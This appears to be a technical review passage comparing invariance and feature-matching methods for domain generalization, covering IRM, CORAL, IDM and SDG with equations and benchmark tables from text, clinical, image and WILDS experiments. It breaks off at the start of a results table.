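IRM beat standard training in all nine comparisons, by 6.9 to 58.1 points, and no standard deviation exceeded 3.2 points. On the training domains, it scored 2.2 to 11.7 points lower than standard training. IRM also relied less on the shortcut in the selection-bias experiments, where its score fell 1.5 to 6.7 points from the training domains to the test domain, compared with 17 to 59 points for standard training.

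These wins came under oracle selection. Grunenwald and colleagues tried penalty weights of 50, 75, 100 and 125 and chose 100 because it gave the best or nearly the best test-domain accuracy in 31 of 48 trial settings. They did not tune the baseline this way. Standard training had higher in-distribution accuracy in all nine settings, so training-domain selection would have favored the weakest penalty. However, the exact weight mattered little for label-generated shortcuts and selection bias. With 20% label noise, all four weights beat standard training by at least 19 points on every dataset. A developer who committed in advance to a strong penalty would have obtained most of the gain without any test data.

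However, the tuning runs cast doubt on the confounding results. Under confounding, standard training beat IRM in these runs at every penalty weight, on every dataset and at every noise level. On book reviews with 20% label noise, standard training reached 75.2% and the best IRM setting 72.3%. Grunenwald and colleagues nevertheless write that all IRM variants consistently did better. The tuning runs average over several shortcut strengths, which may explain part of the discrepancy but is unlikely to explain a reversal in every case. The six wins on the other two kinds of shortcut are better supported.

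### Gender and actors' names

Grunenwald and colleagues then tested meaningful shortcuts, such as a person's gender. They used Bias in Bios, a collection of about 397,000 short biographies labelled with profession and gender, and trained a classifier to distinguish a mostly male profession from a mostly female one, such as physician from nurse. The person's gender was the usual one for the profession in 99% of biographies in one training domain, 80% in the other and none in the test domain. The researchers also flipped 25% of the training labels, because a biography's vocabulary otherwise predicts the profession too well for the classifier to rely on gender.

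IRM raised average test-domain accuracy over ten pairs of professions from 43.35% to 78.78%. It improved accuracy on every pair, but the gain was 57.1 points for professors and psychologists and only 6.6 for DJs and paralegals, with a standard deviation of 13.2. On attorneys and paralegals, IRM raised accuracy from 8.4% to 47.1%, still worse than guessing. IRM gained more on the five pairs whose biographies are most alike in DistilBERT's representation (43.9 points) than on the five most different pairs (26.9 points), mainly because standard training did worse on similar pairs.

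The association between gender and profession is natural, but the researchers set its strength, the difference between the domains and the label noise. They used a penalty weight of 1,000, ten times the weight in the main experiments, and don't say how they selected it. A natural shortcut does much less harm when the true signal is easy to find. In a single run with six professions, standard training still reached 70.6% accuracy on the reversed domain, against 16.7% for guessing, and only about a quarter of its predictions followed gender.

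The gain nearly vanished on ActorCorr, a set of film reviews in which an actor's name replaces a name already in the text. This affects 5% of training reviews. Among these, Morgan Freeman's name appears in positive reviews and Adam Sandler's in negative ones, always in one training domain and 85% of the time in the other. With a penalty weight of 10, IRM scored 74.5% on the test reviews, compared with 73.9% for standard training, a difference of about one standard deviation. With a weight of 100, IRM scored 70.4%.

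The test set contains unchanged reviews, reviews in which the name matches the label, and reviews in which the name suggests the wrong label. The average over all three doesn't show how differently the two models behave.

| Test reviews | Standard training | IRM, penalty weight 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 75.9 | 71.6 |
| Name fits the label | 87.0 | 72.6 |
| Name misleads | 57.4 | 67.1 |

IRM did better only when the name was misleading, by 9.7 points. It lost 4.3 points on unchanged reviews, so removing the shortcut also removed some useful signal. The strong penalty overcorrected too. Inserting Adam Sandler's name into positive reviews raised IRM's accuracy on them by 5.1 points, although the name should have made them look negative. Grunenwald and colleagues suggest that the two names may have unequal associations from pretraining, so that one penalty weight suppresses them at different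 rates.

### Why label noise favors the shortcut

Colored MNIST and most of the text experiments include flipped labels. Grunenwald and colleagues varied the share of flipped labels during tuning. The figures below are test-domain accuracies for shortcuts generated from the labels, with an IRM penalty weight of 100.

| Share of training labels flipped | 0% | 10% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
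| News, standard training | 80.7 | 64.5 | 41.0 | 30.9 |
| News, IRM | 73.3 | 78.2 | 80.2 | 80.5 |
| Book reviews, standard training | 41.2 | 24.8 | 11.2 | 6.1 |
| Book reviews, IRM | 67.6 | 67.1 | 67.2 | 67.2 |

On news without label noise, IRM was 7.4 points worse than standard training, so its large win on news depended on the noise. The noise mattered because the researchers flip labels before inserting the code words. The code word therefore matches the flipped label as often as before, while the text matches it less often. At 20% noise, even a perfect classifier of the text would match only 80% of the training labels, the same share that the code word matches on average.

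Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, describe another way noise favors shortcuts, even when the flips make the shortcut less accurate too. They analyze a linear classifier with many more weights than training examples. Each input has stable features that separate the true labels perfectly, shortcut features that match the true label with frequency $\gamma$, and many random features. The random features are unrelated to the label, but the classifier can use them to memorize individual examples.

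Suppose a share $\eta$ of the $n$ training labels is wrong. A classifier that uses the stable features has to memorize only the $n\eta$ wrongly labeled examples. A classifier that uses the shortcut has to memorize every example in which the shortcut disagrees with the given label, or $n\big(1-\gamma+(2\gamma-1)\eta\big)$ examples. The difference is $n(1-\gamma)(1-2\eta)$. With 1,000 examples, no noise and a shortcut that is right 99% of the time, the stable classifier memorizes 0 examples and the shortcut classifier memorizes 10. With 25% noise, they memorize 250 and 255, so the noise halves the advantage of the stable features.

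This matters because gradient descent on such a problem tends toward the solution with the smallest weights, and each memorized example adds to the weights. Qiao and Low show that, with high probability, the shortcut classifier has the smaller weights overall if

$$\|w_{\text{inv}}\|^2-\|w_{\text{spu}}\|^2\ \ge\ n(1-\gamma)(1-2\eta)\,C,$$

where $w_{\text{inv}}$ and $w_{\text{spu}}$ are the weights that the two classifiers put on the stable features and the shortcut, and $C$ is the average cost of memorizing one example. The left side is large when the true signal is harder to learn than the shortcut. More noise or a stronger shortcut makes the right side smaller, so the condition is easier to meet, while more data makes it harder to meet.

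The theorem compares two classifiers that each use only one kind of feature, so it does not identify the classifier that training will find. Qiao and Low acknowledge that a mixture of both kinds of feature may have smaller weights than either classifier. The effect also depends on limited data. They prove that, with unlimited data and fewer than half the labels flipped in a two-class problem, the best classifier for the true labels remains an optimum of standard training. This result does not apply to Colored MNIST, where the color follows the flipped label.

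According to Qiao and Low, IRM resists this effect because its penalty interferes with memorization. For a single example with label 1, let $\phi$ be the log-odds that the model gives to that label and $\sigma(\phi)$ the corresponding probability. IRM's gradient is then the ordinary gradient multiplied by

$$\alpha(\phi)=1+2\lambda\phi\big[\sigma(\phi)+\phi\,\sigma(\phi)(1-\sigma(\phi))-1\big].$$

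When $\alpha$ is negative, training pushes the model to be less confident in the given label. With $\lambda=100$, this happens when the model gives that label a probability between just over 50% and about 78%. If the model can fit a wrong label only by memorizing it individually, training therefore starts to push its confidence back down almost as soon as the probability passes 50%. Qiao and Low suggest that only patterns shared by most of the data can raise the probability above this range. The formula is a simplification, since the real penalty squares the average slope over a whole domain, where examples can offset one another.

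Their experiments on Colored MNIST agree with the argument. Standard training was competitive with almost no label noise, but IRM and V-REx outperformed it as the noise grew. After 20,000 training steps instead of 5,000, IRM and V-REx still had not memorized many of the wrong labels, although complete memorization would also have minimized their objectives.

The advantage disappeared on four DomainBed datasets. Qiao and Low flipped 10% or 25% of the training labels, started from a pretrained ResNet-50, and chose settings by accuracy on part of the test domain, which should favor the penalties. These are the results with 25% of labels flipped:

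| Method | PACS | VLCS | Office-Home | Terra Incognita |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 74.5 | 71.9 | 54.9 | 48.5 |
| IRM | 71.0 | 70.3 | 53.9 | 44.4 |
| V-REx | 73.5 | 71.8 | 53.0 | 48.9 |
| Mixup | 75.2 | 71.9 | 57.5 | 51.3 |

IRM did worse than standard training on all four datasets, and V-REx did better only on Terra Incognita, by 0.4 points. Mixup, which has no invariance penalty, did best or tied for best on each dataset.

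Qiao and Low offer several explanations. Pretraining and data augmentation shorten training, which leaves less time to memorize. The researchers observed little memorization by any method on photographs of birds whose background matched the species more than 95% of the time. A real shortcut may also be no easier to learn than the true signal. In a dataset of celebrity portraits where gender correlates with hair color, for example, gender may be harder to recognize than blond hair. The training domains can also have shortcuts of similar strength. On modified versions of the bird and portrait datasets, the strength of the shortcut differed by less than two points between training domains, compared with ten points on Colored MNIST. When there are many domains, each with its own shortcuts, the combined shortcuts may be harder to learn than the true signal. Of these explanations, only the two-point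 difference was measured in the data, and the researchers did not test the others separately.

### Hospital records

*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2021) compared standard training with seven specialized methods on records from intensive care units across the United States. The task was to predict from a patient's first 48 hours whether the patient would die in hospital. The domains were regions of the country, with the Midwest, West and Northeast for training and the South for testing. The training regions had about 18,000 patients, of whom some 2,000 died. The score was AUROC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived, so guessing scores 0.5.

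Without a planted shortcut, standard training scored 0.879 on southern patients. A model trained on southern patients scored 0.852, so there was no loss for the specialized methods to recover. Those methods scored between 0.856 and 0.876 under training-domain selection. When Zhang and colleagues varied the weight of the invariance penalties on these data, the best results came from weights so small that the methods amounted to standard training, and strong penalties did significant harm. Fixing a strong penalty in advance would have worked on the text data, but it risks this harm if no shortcut is present.

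The researchers then added a false clue to each record, a copy of the outcome that was wrong at a rate that depended on the region. The clue was wrong 90% of the time in the test domain. In the most extreme version, it was wrong 0%, 10% and 20% of the time in the three training regions, so in one of them it always matched the outcome.

They selected settings in two ways. One was ordinary training-domain selection. The other used a separate group of patients whose hospitals had no recorded region, and for whom the clue was wrong half the time and therefore useless. The second rule is less generous than an oracle, but it requires labelled data in which the shortcut already fails.

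| Clue wrong in training regions | Selection data | Standard training | IRM | Best specialized method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0%, 10%, 20% | training regions | 0.305 | 0.347 | 0.400 (IGA) |
| 0%, 10%, 20% | separate patients | 0.678 | 0.733 | 0.733 (IRM) |
| 20%, 30%, 40% | training regions | 0.694 | 0.704 | 0.726 (IGA) |
| 20%, 30%, 40% | separate patients | 0.697 | 0.748 | 0.757 (IGA) |
| 40%, 50%, 60% | training regions | 0.865 | 0.862 | 0.872 (CORAL) |
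| 40%, 50%, 60% | separate patients | 0.865 | 0.868 | 0.868 (IRM) |

IGA aligns the training gradients of different domains. With the extreme clue and training-domain selection, it beat standard training by 0.095. The difference was statistically clear but of no practical use, because IGA's score of 0.400 was worse than guessing. The selection data mattered far more than the method. Selecting on the separate patients instead of the training regions raised standard training's score from 0.305 to 0.678. Under this second rule, IRM's lead of 0.055 over standard training is not clear, because standard training's scores had a standard deviation of 0.087 over five repetitions. Even the best of these scores was well below the 0.871 that standard training reached under the same rule on records without the clue. In the last two rows, where the clue was uninformative on average, standard training ignored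 it, so other methods had little room to improve.

Zhang and colleagues also planted a selection bias, the kind of shortcut that IRM overcame in all three text datasets. They dropped patients until, in one training region, 80% of the remaining men and 5% of the remaining women had died, with milder imbalances in the other two. In the test region, 10% of the men and 50% of the women had died. Under training-domain selection, standard training scored 0.766 and IRM 0.760. With the separate patients, IRM again did no better (0.769 against 0.778). Giving the models each patient's gender lowered both scores to about 0.65.

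### The gap between the training domains

In the worked example for Colored MNIST, the invariance penalty also weakens quickly as the shortcut's strength becomes more similar across the training domains. Suppose color matches the label 85% of the time on average, with a rate of $0.85 + \Delta/2$ in one training domain and $0.85 - \Delta/2$ in the other. The slopes of the color rule are then $\pm 1.73\,\Delta/2$, and IRM's squared penalty on the two domains adds up to about $1.5\,\Delta^2$. Halving the gap $\Delta$ divides the penalty by four, so the penalty's weight must be four times as large to have the same effect.

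| Gap between training domains | Penalty weight at which the shape rule beats the color rule |
|---|---|
| 20 points | 5 |
| 10 points (Colored MNIST) | 19 |
| 5 points | 74 |
| 2 points | about 460 |

These are minimum values, since excluding a rule that mixes color and shape takes a larger weight. They suggest why the penalties had so little difference to act on in the modified bird and portrait datasets, where the gaps were under two points. At a gap of zero, color is as stable as shape, so no weight is large enough to exclude it.

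Grunenwald and colleagues varied the gap in shortcut strength between training domains on text while keeping the average strength fixed, at 85% for label-generated shortcuts and selection bias. IRM often began to discard the shortcut at a small gap, and its test-domain accuracy tended to rise as the gap widened. Their main experiments used a gap of 20 points. The gap in ActorCorr was 15 points, but only one review in twenty contained the shortcut, so the loss differed little between the domains and the penalty had little to act on.

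A wider gap between training regions can also help standard training. Zhang and colleagues added noise to each patient's admission weight, shifted up for patients who died and down for survivors, and reversed the shift in the test domain. Under training-domain selection, doubling the gap between the shifts in neighboring training regions raised standard training from 0.388 to 0.556 and IRM from 0.386 to 0.557. This is probably because the wider spacing included a region with no shift, where a model that relied on the false signal did badly. Risk Variance Penalization, the modified form of V-REx, benefited more from the extra variety, rising from 0.418 to 0.655. This was the clearest win in the hospital experiments, but the score was still more than 0.2 below the one without the planted noise. When the average shift was twice as large, doubling the gap barely helped any method.

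Zhang and colleagues also found that some methods beat standard training on Colored MNIST when the two training domains had the same distribution. They attribute this to stopping training when validation accuracy was highest and to chance differences between batches. Such a win is not evidence that a method has detected an unstable feature.

### Why text and hospital records gave different results

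The text and hospital experiments differ in too many ways to isolate one cause, and accuracy and AUROC are not on the same scale. However, the size of the gap in the shortcut's strength between domains explains little, because the strength changed by 20 points from the most to the least reliable domain in both the main text experiments and the hospital experiments with a false clue.

The selection rule probably explains more. Grunenwald and colleagues considered only strong penalties and chose among them by test-domain accuracy. Zhang and colleagues chose among ten random settings for each method without using the test domain. In the hospital data, changing the selection rule alone raised IRM from 0.347 to 0.733 against the extreme clue. But the change produced no gain against the selection bias, so the selection rule cannot be the whole explanation.

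Freezing the language model also made it easier for the penalty to remove the shortcut. A linear layer with 768 inputs can memorize few of the 70,000 or more training texts, and it can only reweight features that DistilBERT already provides. Zhang and colleagues trained a whole recurrent network, which reads a record hour by hour, on 18,000 patients. Such a network can lower the penalty in more ways without giving up the shortcut, and with only about 2,000 deaths, the estimated differences between regions are noisy. Grunenwald and colleagues list the frozen model as a limitation and leave tests on fully trained language models to future work.

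The strength of the true signal relative to the shortcut also matters. In the text experiments with code words, label noise weakened the true signal, so standard training scored as low as 11.7%, leaving other methods much room to improve. The hospital records had no added label noise, and the true signal was strong enough for an AUROC of 0.879. When the shortcut was moderately reliable, standard training combined it with the true signal and still scored about 0.69. When the shortcut was nearly perfect, standard training failed, but training-domain selection then favored models that relied on the shortcut, whichever method was used.

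Class proportions may also have played a part. Grunenwald and colleagues kept them equal in all domains and explain that the best classifier can otherwise change between domains even if the true signal doesn't. In the hospital experiment with selection bias, the share of patients who died ranged from about 32% to 45% across the training regions and was about 17% in the test region. When proportions differ like this, an invariance penalty can discourage a model from using the true signal as well as the shortcut.

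### Synthetic photographs

Spawrious is a collection of 152,064 artificial photographs of four dog breeds against six backgrounds, including beach, jungle and snow. Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) generated the pictures with Stable Diffusion, a model that turns text descriptions into images. They ran a captioning program on each picture and kept only those whose captions contained the right keywords, such as "dog".

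In the one-to-one version, each breed has its own background in 97% of its pictures in one training domain and 87% in the other. The remaining pictures show a background common to all breeds. In the test domain, all but one of the backgrounds belonged to a different breed during training.

In the many-to-many version, two breeds share two backgrounds, the other two breeds share two others, and the test domain swaps the pairs of backgrounds. Bulldogs and dachshunds appear only on dirt or in the jungle during training, and only on snow or a beach in the test domain. Each pair of breeds is therefore perfectly linked to its pair of backgrounds in both training domains, so the training data doesn't show that the link is unstable, and an invariance penalty does not directly discourage a model from relying on it.

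Each version has an easy, a medium and a hard split. In the one-to-one version, only the medium split tests dogs on a background that its training pictures never show, with corgis on snow. Lynch and colleagues ranked the splits by how well standard training did in trial runs and don't explain why some are harder. They used training-domain selection, and the table gives test-domain accuracy for a pretrained ResNet-50.

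| Split | Standard training | IRM | CORAL | CausIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one, easy | 77.5 | 75.5 | 89.7 | 89.3 |
| One-to-one, medium | 76.6 | 76.4 | 81.1 | 78.6 |
| One-to-one, hard | 71.3 | 74.9 | 79.7 | 80.4 |
| Many-to-many, easy | 83.8 | 76.2 | 81.3 | 85.8 |
| Many-to-many, medium | 53.1 | 67.8 | 65.2 | 63.2 |
| Many-to-many, hard | 58.7 | 60.9 | 68.0 | 68.9 |
| Average | 70.2 | 71.9 | 77.5 | 77.2 |

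Like CORAL, CausIRL penalizes differences between the domains' feature distributions, but it derives its penalty from a causal argument. On the larger ResNet-50, both beat standard training by about seven points on average. On the smaller ResNet-18, both beat it on all six splits, by more than seven points on average. GroupDRO gained 2.4 points on the ResNet-50 and 0.4 on the ResNet-18. IRM gained 1.8 points on the ResNet-50 but lost 2.5 on the ResNet-18. On the medium many-to-many split, IRM was nearly 15 points ahead of standard training with the ResNet-50 and 9 points behind with the ResNet-18, so its result on that split is weak evidence about the method. MMD-AAE, which aligns features with the help of an additional network, was the best method on the ResNet-18 (71.9%) but no better than standard training on the ResNet-50 (70.2%).

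A method's lead on a single split is uncertain. Lynch and colleagues report deviations of 0.00 to 0.09, which make sense only as fractions, so the scores vary by up to nine points. The specialized methods also had a somewhat larger tuning budget, since they reused the learning rate and weight decay found for standard training and then received ten more trials for their own settings. Still, CORAL and CausIRL improved on standard training with both networks and on almost every split. Replacing the ResNet-18 with a ResNet-50 improved standard training by 7.1 points, about the same as the gains from CORAL and CausIRL.

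CORAL kept its gain under training-domain selection, unlike IRM on Colored MNIST, probably because it was about as accurate as the other methods on the training domains. Every method scored 98% to 99% on held-out pictures from those domains. The breed is visible in the pictures and the researchers flipped no labels, so a model can rely less on the background and still classify the training dogs correctly. On Colored MNIST, where some labels are flipped, a model that stops using color loses accuracy on the training domains.

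## CORAL on DomainBed: matching feature statistics across domains

CORAL beat standard training by about seven points on the synthetic dog photographs, and it had the highest average score in the 2021 version of DomainBed. It penalizes differences between domains in the features that the network computes. This penalty doesn't use the labels, whereas IRM and V-REx compare how well a model predicts the labels in different domains.

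### The penalty and an example

Sun and Saenko (2016) designed CORAL, short for correlation alignment, for developers who have labelled data from one domain (the source, $S$) and unlabelled inputs from the domain where they will use the model (the target, $T$). The network turns each input into $d$ numbers, its features. Within each domain, the covariance matrix $C$ records how much each feature varies (on the diagonal) and how each pair of features varies together (off the diagonal). For a batch of $n$ inputs whose features form the rows of a matrix $D$,

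$$C=\frac{1}{n-1}\Big(D^\top D-\frac{1}{n}(\mathbf{1}^\top D)^\top(\mathbf{1}^\top D)\Big),$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. The CORAL loss is

$$\ell_{\text{CORAL}}=\frac{1}{4d^2}\,\|C_S-C_T\|_F^2,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. Training minimizes the usual classification loss plus a weighted CORAL loss.

In domain generalization there are no target inputs, so the penalty can only compare the training domains with one another. The version in DomainBed also matches the mean $\mu$ of each feature. Up to the scaling of the two terms, the penalty for training domains $i$ and $j$ is

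$$\|\mu_i-\mu_j\|^2+\frac{1}{4d^2}\|C_i-C_j\|_F^2.$$

Suppose a network computes two features for pictures of animals, one for the shape of the ears and one for how colorful the picture is. The training domains are photographs and sketches:

| | Mean (ears, color) | Variance of ears | Variance of color | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | (2, 6) | 1 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Sketches | (2, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

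The means differ only in color, by 5, so the first term is 25. The covariance matrices differ by 3 in the variance of color and by 0.5 in each of the two off-diagonal entries, so the second term is $(9+0.25+0.25)/16\approx 0.59$. If the network halves its color feature, the two terms fall to 6.25 and 0.04. If it drops color, both are zero. The ear feature alone adds nothing to the penalty, which encourages the network to rely on ears.

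The network can also reduce the penalty without changing what it relies on. If it halves both features, the terms fall to 6.25 and 0.04 as well, and the classifier can make the same predictions by doubling its weights. A low CORAL penalty is therefore weak evidence that the network represents the domains similarly.

### The scores on DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran CORAL for both versions of DomainBed. The table shows test-domain accuracy under training-domain selection, with standard errors where available. The last CORAL figure for Terra Incognita is calculated from the published average.

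| Dataset | Standard training, 2020 | CORAL, 2020 | Standard training, 2021 | CORAL, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 52.0 ± 0.1 | 51.7 ± 0.1 | 51.5 ± 0.1 | 51.5 ± 0.1 |
| Rotated MNIST | 98.0 ± 0.0 | 98.1 ± 0.1 | 98.0 ± 0.0 | 98.0 ± 0.1 |
| VLCS | 77.4 ± 0.3 | 77.7 ± 0.5 | 77.5 ± 0.4 | 78.8 |
| PACS | 85.7 ± 0.5 | 86.0 ± 0.2 | 85.5 ± 0.2 | 86.2 ± 0.3 |
| Office-Home | 67.5 ± 0.5 | 68.6 ± 0.4 | 66.5 ± 0.3 | 68.7 |
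| Terra Incognita | 47.2 ± 0.4 | 46.4 ± 0.8 | 46.1 ± 1.8 | about 48 |
| DomainNet | 41.2 ± 0.2 | 41.8 ± 0.2 | 40.9 ± 0.1 | 41.5 ± 0.1 |
| Average | 67.0 | 67.2 | 66.6 | 67.5 |

Without DomainNet, the 2021 averages are 71.8% for CORAL and 70.9% for standard training, so the lead is 0.9 points either way.

CORAL's largest gain over standard training is on Office-Home, where it led by 2.2 points in 2021. If its standard error there was about the same as in 2020, the lead is about 4.4 standard errors. With only three repetitions per method, chance alone would produce a lead that large about once in a hundred comparisons, and DomainBed includes 91. In 2020, CORAL led by only 1.1 points. Its own score hardly changed between the versions, and half of its 2021 lead came from a lower score for standard training. A real advantage of one to two points fits both sets of results.

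Matching features may not be the reason for it, though. In 2020, Mixup, which matches nothing, scored 69.0% on Office-Home, slightly above CORAL.

CORAL's lead on DomainNet was 0.6 points in both the 2020 and 2021 versions, which was about four standard errors in 2021. Its lead grew from 0.3 to 1.3 points on VLCS and from 0.3 to 0.7 points on PACS, but neither lead was more than about two standard errors. On Terra Incognita, CORAL was behind in 2020 and ahead in 2021, when the standard error for standard training was 1.8 points. CORAL gained nothing on the two datasets of digits.

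### Where matching should help

CORAL's lead held up best on Office-Home and DomainNet, which both show the same kinds of objects in different styles, such as clip art and photographs. Feature matching is best suited to differences like these. If one domain has mostly colorful pictures and the other has none, color distinguishes the domains but doesn't help identify the object, so removing it does little harm to accuracy.

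Xin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, call this a diversity shift, meaning that some values of a feature occur in one domain but not in another. In a correlation shift, the feature takes the same values in every domain but its relation to the label changes, as with color in Colored MNIST. They cite an earlier benchmark in which methods that did well on one kind of shift tended to do poorly on the other.

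CORAL cannot detect the color shortcut in Colored MNIST. If a network's only feature is +1 for red images and −1 for green ones, that feature has mean 0 and variance 1 in all three domains, because half of the images in each domain are red. The penalty is therefore zero, even though color predicts the label correctly 90% of the time in one domain and 10% of the time in the reversed one.

CORAL probably did better on the synthetic dog photographs because the frequency of backgrounds differs between their training domains. In the one-to-one version, the background common to all breeds appears in 3% of the pictures in one training domain and 13% in the other, while the frequency of breeds is the same in both if each breed has the same number of pictures. CORAL therefore penalizes background features, even though it has no information about which breed goes with which background. It does not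 penalize a shortcut that is equally common in every training domain.

### Where matching must hurt

Matching also goes wrong when class proportions differ between domains. Suppose 80% of the photographs show dogs and 20% show cats, and the sketches have the reverse. A perfect feature, +1 for dogs and −1 for cats, has a mean of 0.6 in the photographs and −0.6 in the sketches. The CORAL penalty on the means is $1.2^2=1.44$, which discourages the network from using this feature even though it classifies every animal correctly.

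If the network matched the two domains completely, it would have to predict "dog" for the same share $p$ of images in both. The error is at least $|0.8-p|$ on the photographs and at least $|0.2-p|$ on the sketches. These add up to at least 0.6, so the average error is at least 30% for any classifier on these features. Standard training has no such limit. Sun and Saenko's original penalty would not penalize this particular difference, because the variance of the feature is 0.64 in both domains, but it would penalize a change from 80% dogs to 50%.

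Class proportions often differ between domains in real data. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* reports that they differ substantially between the cameras in Terra Incognita. It also reports that only Camelyon17, of the seven datasets in WILDS, a benchmark of real distribution shifts, was designed to keep them equal. They also differed in the hospital experiment with selection bias.

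Dong, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization*, give the theory behind these cases. (This is not the group that built MMDG-Bench.) They treat each domain $D$ as a random draw and split the shift in a network's features $R$ and labels $Y$ into two parts:

$$I(R,Y;D)=I(R;D)+I(Y;D\mid R).$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The first part is how much information the features carry about the domain, and matching reduces it. The second part is how much the relation between features and label changes with the domain, and matching features does not directly reduce it. In the color-only example, the first part is zero and the second accounts for the entire shift.

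Their main result on features bounds the chance that a classifier does much worse on the test domains than on an average domain. If $L_t$ is the expected loss on the test domains, $L$ the average over all possible domains and $M$ the largest possible loss, then for any margin $\epsilon$,

$$\Pr\{L_t-L\ge\epsilon\}\ \le\ \frac{M}{\epsilon\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{I(R;D)}+\frac{2L^*}{\epsilon}.$$

$L^*$ is the lowest average loss that any classifier could reach with these features. Dong, Gong and colleagues interpret it as a measure of label noise, and conclude that matching features helps when there is little noise.

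The bound is useful for seeing what matters, but it is far too loose to predict accuracy. Suppose the loss is the error rate, so $M=1$, and the margin is ten points. With $L^*=0$, the bound guarantees a probability of at most one half only if $I(R;D)$ is below 0.005, which means the features reveal almost nothing about the domain. If color is the only feature used on Colored MNIST, $I(R;D)=0$, but color matches the label in only 60% of images on average over the three domains. Then $L^*=0.4$ and the bound is 8, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1.

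The bound also involves domains the developer has never seen, but training can reduce $I(R;D)$ only among the training domains. Dong, Gong and colleagues show that this is a good substitute only when the trained model depends little on which domains it saw, and that matching the domains' gradients (the directions in which each domain's loss would change the weights) reduces this dependence. They therefore argue that a method needs to match both features and gradients.

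IDM, which matches both gradients and features across domains, scored 71.2% on DomainBed under oracle selection, against 69.2% for CORAL and 68.7% for standard training. Most of this lead comes from Colored MNIST, where IDM scored 72.0% and standard training 57.8%. On the other six datasets, IDM averaged 71.1%, CORAL 71.0% and standard training 70.5%, so matching gradients as well as features made almost no difference there.

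### Small batches and missing information

CORAL's summary of the features is also crude. *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2016) acknowledges that the method captures only second-order statistics and may not preserve other structure in the data. For example, Dong, Gong and colleagues point out that CORAL treats a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 as identical to a uniform distribution between $-\sqrt{3}$ and $\sqrt{3}$, because the two have the same mean and variance.

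A ResNet-50 computes 2,048 features, and their covariance matrix has about two million distinct entries. A training step typically estimates that matrix from a few dozen images per domain. Dong, Gong and colleagues prove that when there are more features than data points plus one, there can be infinitely many different domains that the batch cannot distinguish. They therefore argue for matching each feature separately. IDM does this by sorting each feature's values within each domain and comparing the sorted values across domains.

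The six-dataset averages above suggest that this precision matters little on images. CORAL's crude matching and IDM's finer matching ended up 0.1 points apart.

### Invariance without accuracy

*Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* shows that matching can fail even when the class proportions are equal. It also proves that a network that makes no errors on the training domains makes none on the test domains if the features within each class have the same distribution across all training and test domains. CORAL does not ensure this strong condition. It matches all classes together, so the dogs of one domain may end up with the same features as the cats of another, and it doesn't use data from the test domains.

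Their version of Colored MNIST gives each digit its own random color in each domain. CORAL and most other methods made only the training domains look alike, and the error on unseen domains usually exceeded 80%. The exception was a penalty that makes features independent of the domain within each class. At the right strength, it reduced the error to 9% on both training and unseen domains. A slightly stronger penalty made the features collapse and raised the training error.

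The result was different on Camelyon17, a tumor-detection dataset of 450,000 small images of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals. Every method made the unseen hospital about as hard to tell apart from the training hospitals as they were from each other, so matching succeeded in that sense. But the features separated tumor from healthy tissue less well in the unseen hospital, and this was the largest source of error for the better models. How alike the domains looked did not correlate with accuracy on a new domain. Standard training also moved toward features that were alike across hospitals, and they too separated tumor from healthy tissue less well in the unseen hospital.

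The researchers then froze a ResNet-50 so that its features could not change, and trained only a linear classifier on top. The network had been pretrained on ImageNet photographs without labels using BYOL, another group's method.

| Model on Camelyon17 | Error, validation hospital | Error, test hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training from random weights | 16.4% | 28.7% |
| Standard training on frozen features | 13.8% | 7.7% |
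| Same, without weight decay | 9.7% | 7.0% |
| GroupDRO on frozen features | 14.0% | 7.8% |
| IRM on frozen features | 14.7% | 8.1% |

Pretraining cut the test error by about three quarters, and the specialized methods gave no further improvement. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the frozen network has a different architecture and was trained on a million extra photographs, but it suggests that good features matter more than matching features across domains. CORAL can't be tested on a frozen network, because its penalty works by changing the features.

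DomainBed uses a ResNet-50 for all but its two digit datasets. That network is small next to current pretrained models, so the scores above don't show whether CORAL would improve a current one. One reason to doubt that it would is that, in MMDG-Bench, a newer type of network nearly removed the gain from specialized methods on the kitchen videos.

### When the penalty raises training error

Sener and Koltun (2023), in *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk*, offer a different explanation for CORAL's weak results. The expected loss on a new domain is the loss on the training domains plus the gap between the two losses. A penalty like CORAL's may shrink the gap but raise the loss on the training domains. If it raises that loss by more than it shrinks the gap, standard training does better on the new domain.

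In published results on WILDS, CORAL had a smaller gap between training and unseen domains than standard training in seven of nine problems, but standard training scored higher on the unseen domains in seven of nine. The most extreme reported case is OGB-MolPCBA, a collection of molecules. CORAL scored 18.4 on the training domains and 17.9 on the unseen ones, a gap of 0.5 points. Standard training had about the same gap but scored much higher on both, at 27.8 and 27.2.

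Their remedy is to minimize the penalty only among models with the lowest training loss:

$$\min_\theta\ \text{Penalty}(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\theta\in\arg\min_{\theta'}\ \mathcal{L}(\theta'),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $\mathcal{L}$ for the training loss. Large networks can fit the training data in many ways, so there are many models left for the penalty to choose among. In practice, training can't guarantee the lowest loss, so Sener and Koltun only ask that it reach a point where the loss has stopped improving.

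Their algorithm, Satisficing Domain Generalization (SDG), computes the ordinary gradient of the loss at each step $t$ and allows the update to deviate from it by at most $D/\sqrt{t}$, where $D$ here is a constant. Within that limit, it looks for the update with the lowest penalty. To keep this manageable, it considers only two options for each weight, a step along the gradient or an equally large step in the opposite direction, and picks between them at random with probabilities that favor the lower penalty. The penalty has a lot of influence early in training, but later the updates approach those of standard training, and the researchers prove that the method then converges under the usual smoothness assumptions.

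They tested SDG on seven WILDS datasets, giving each method the same tuning budget and computing time, and used separate validation domains to decide when to stop training. The table shows scores on the unseen domains, with standard deviations across runs.

| Dataset and score | Standard training | CORAL | CORAL with SDG |
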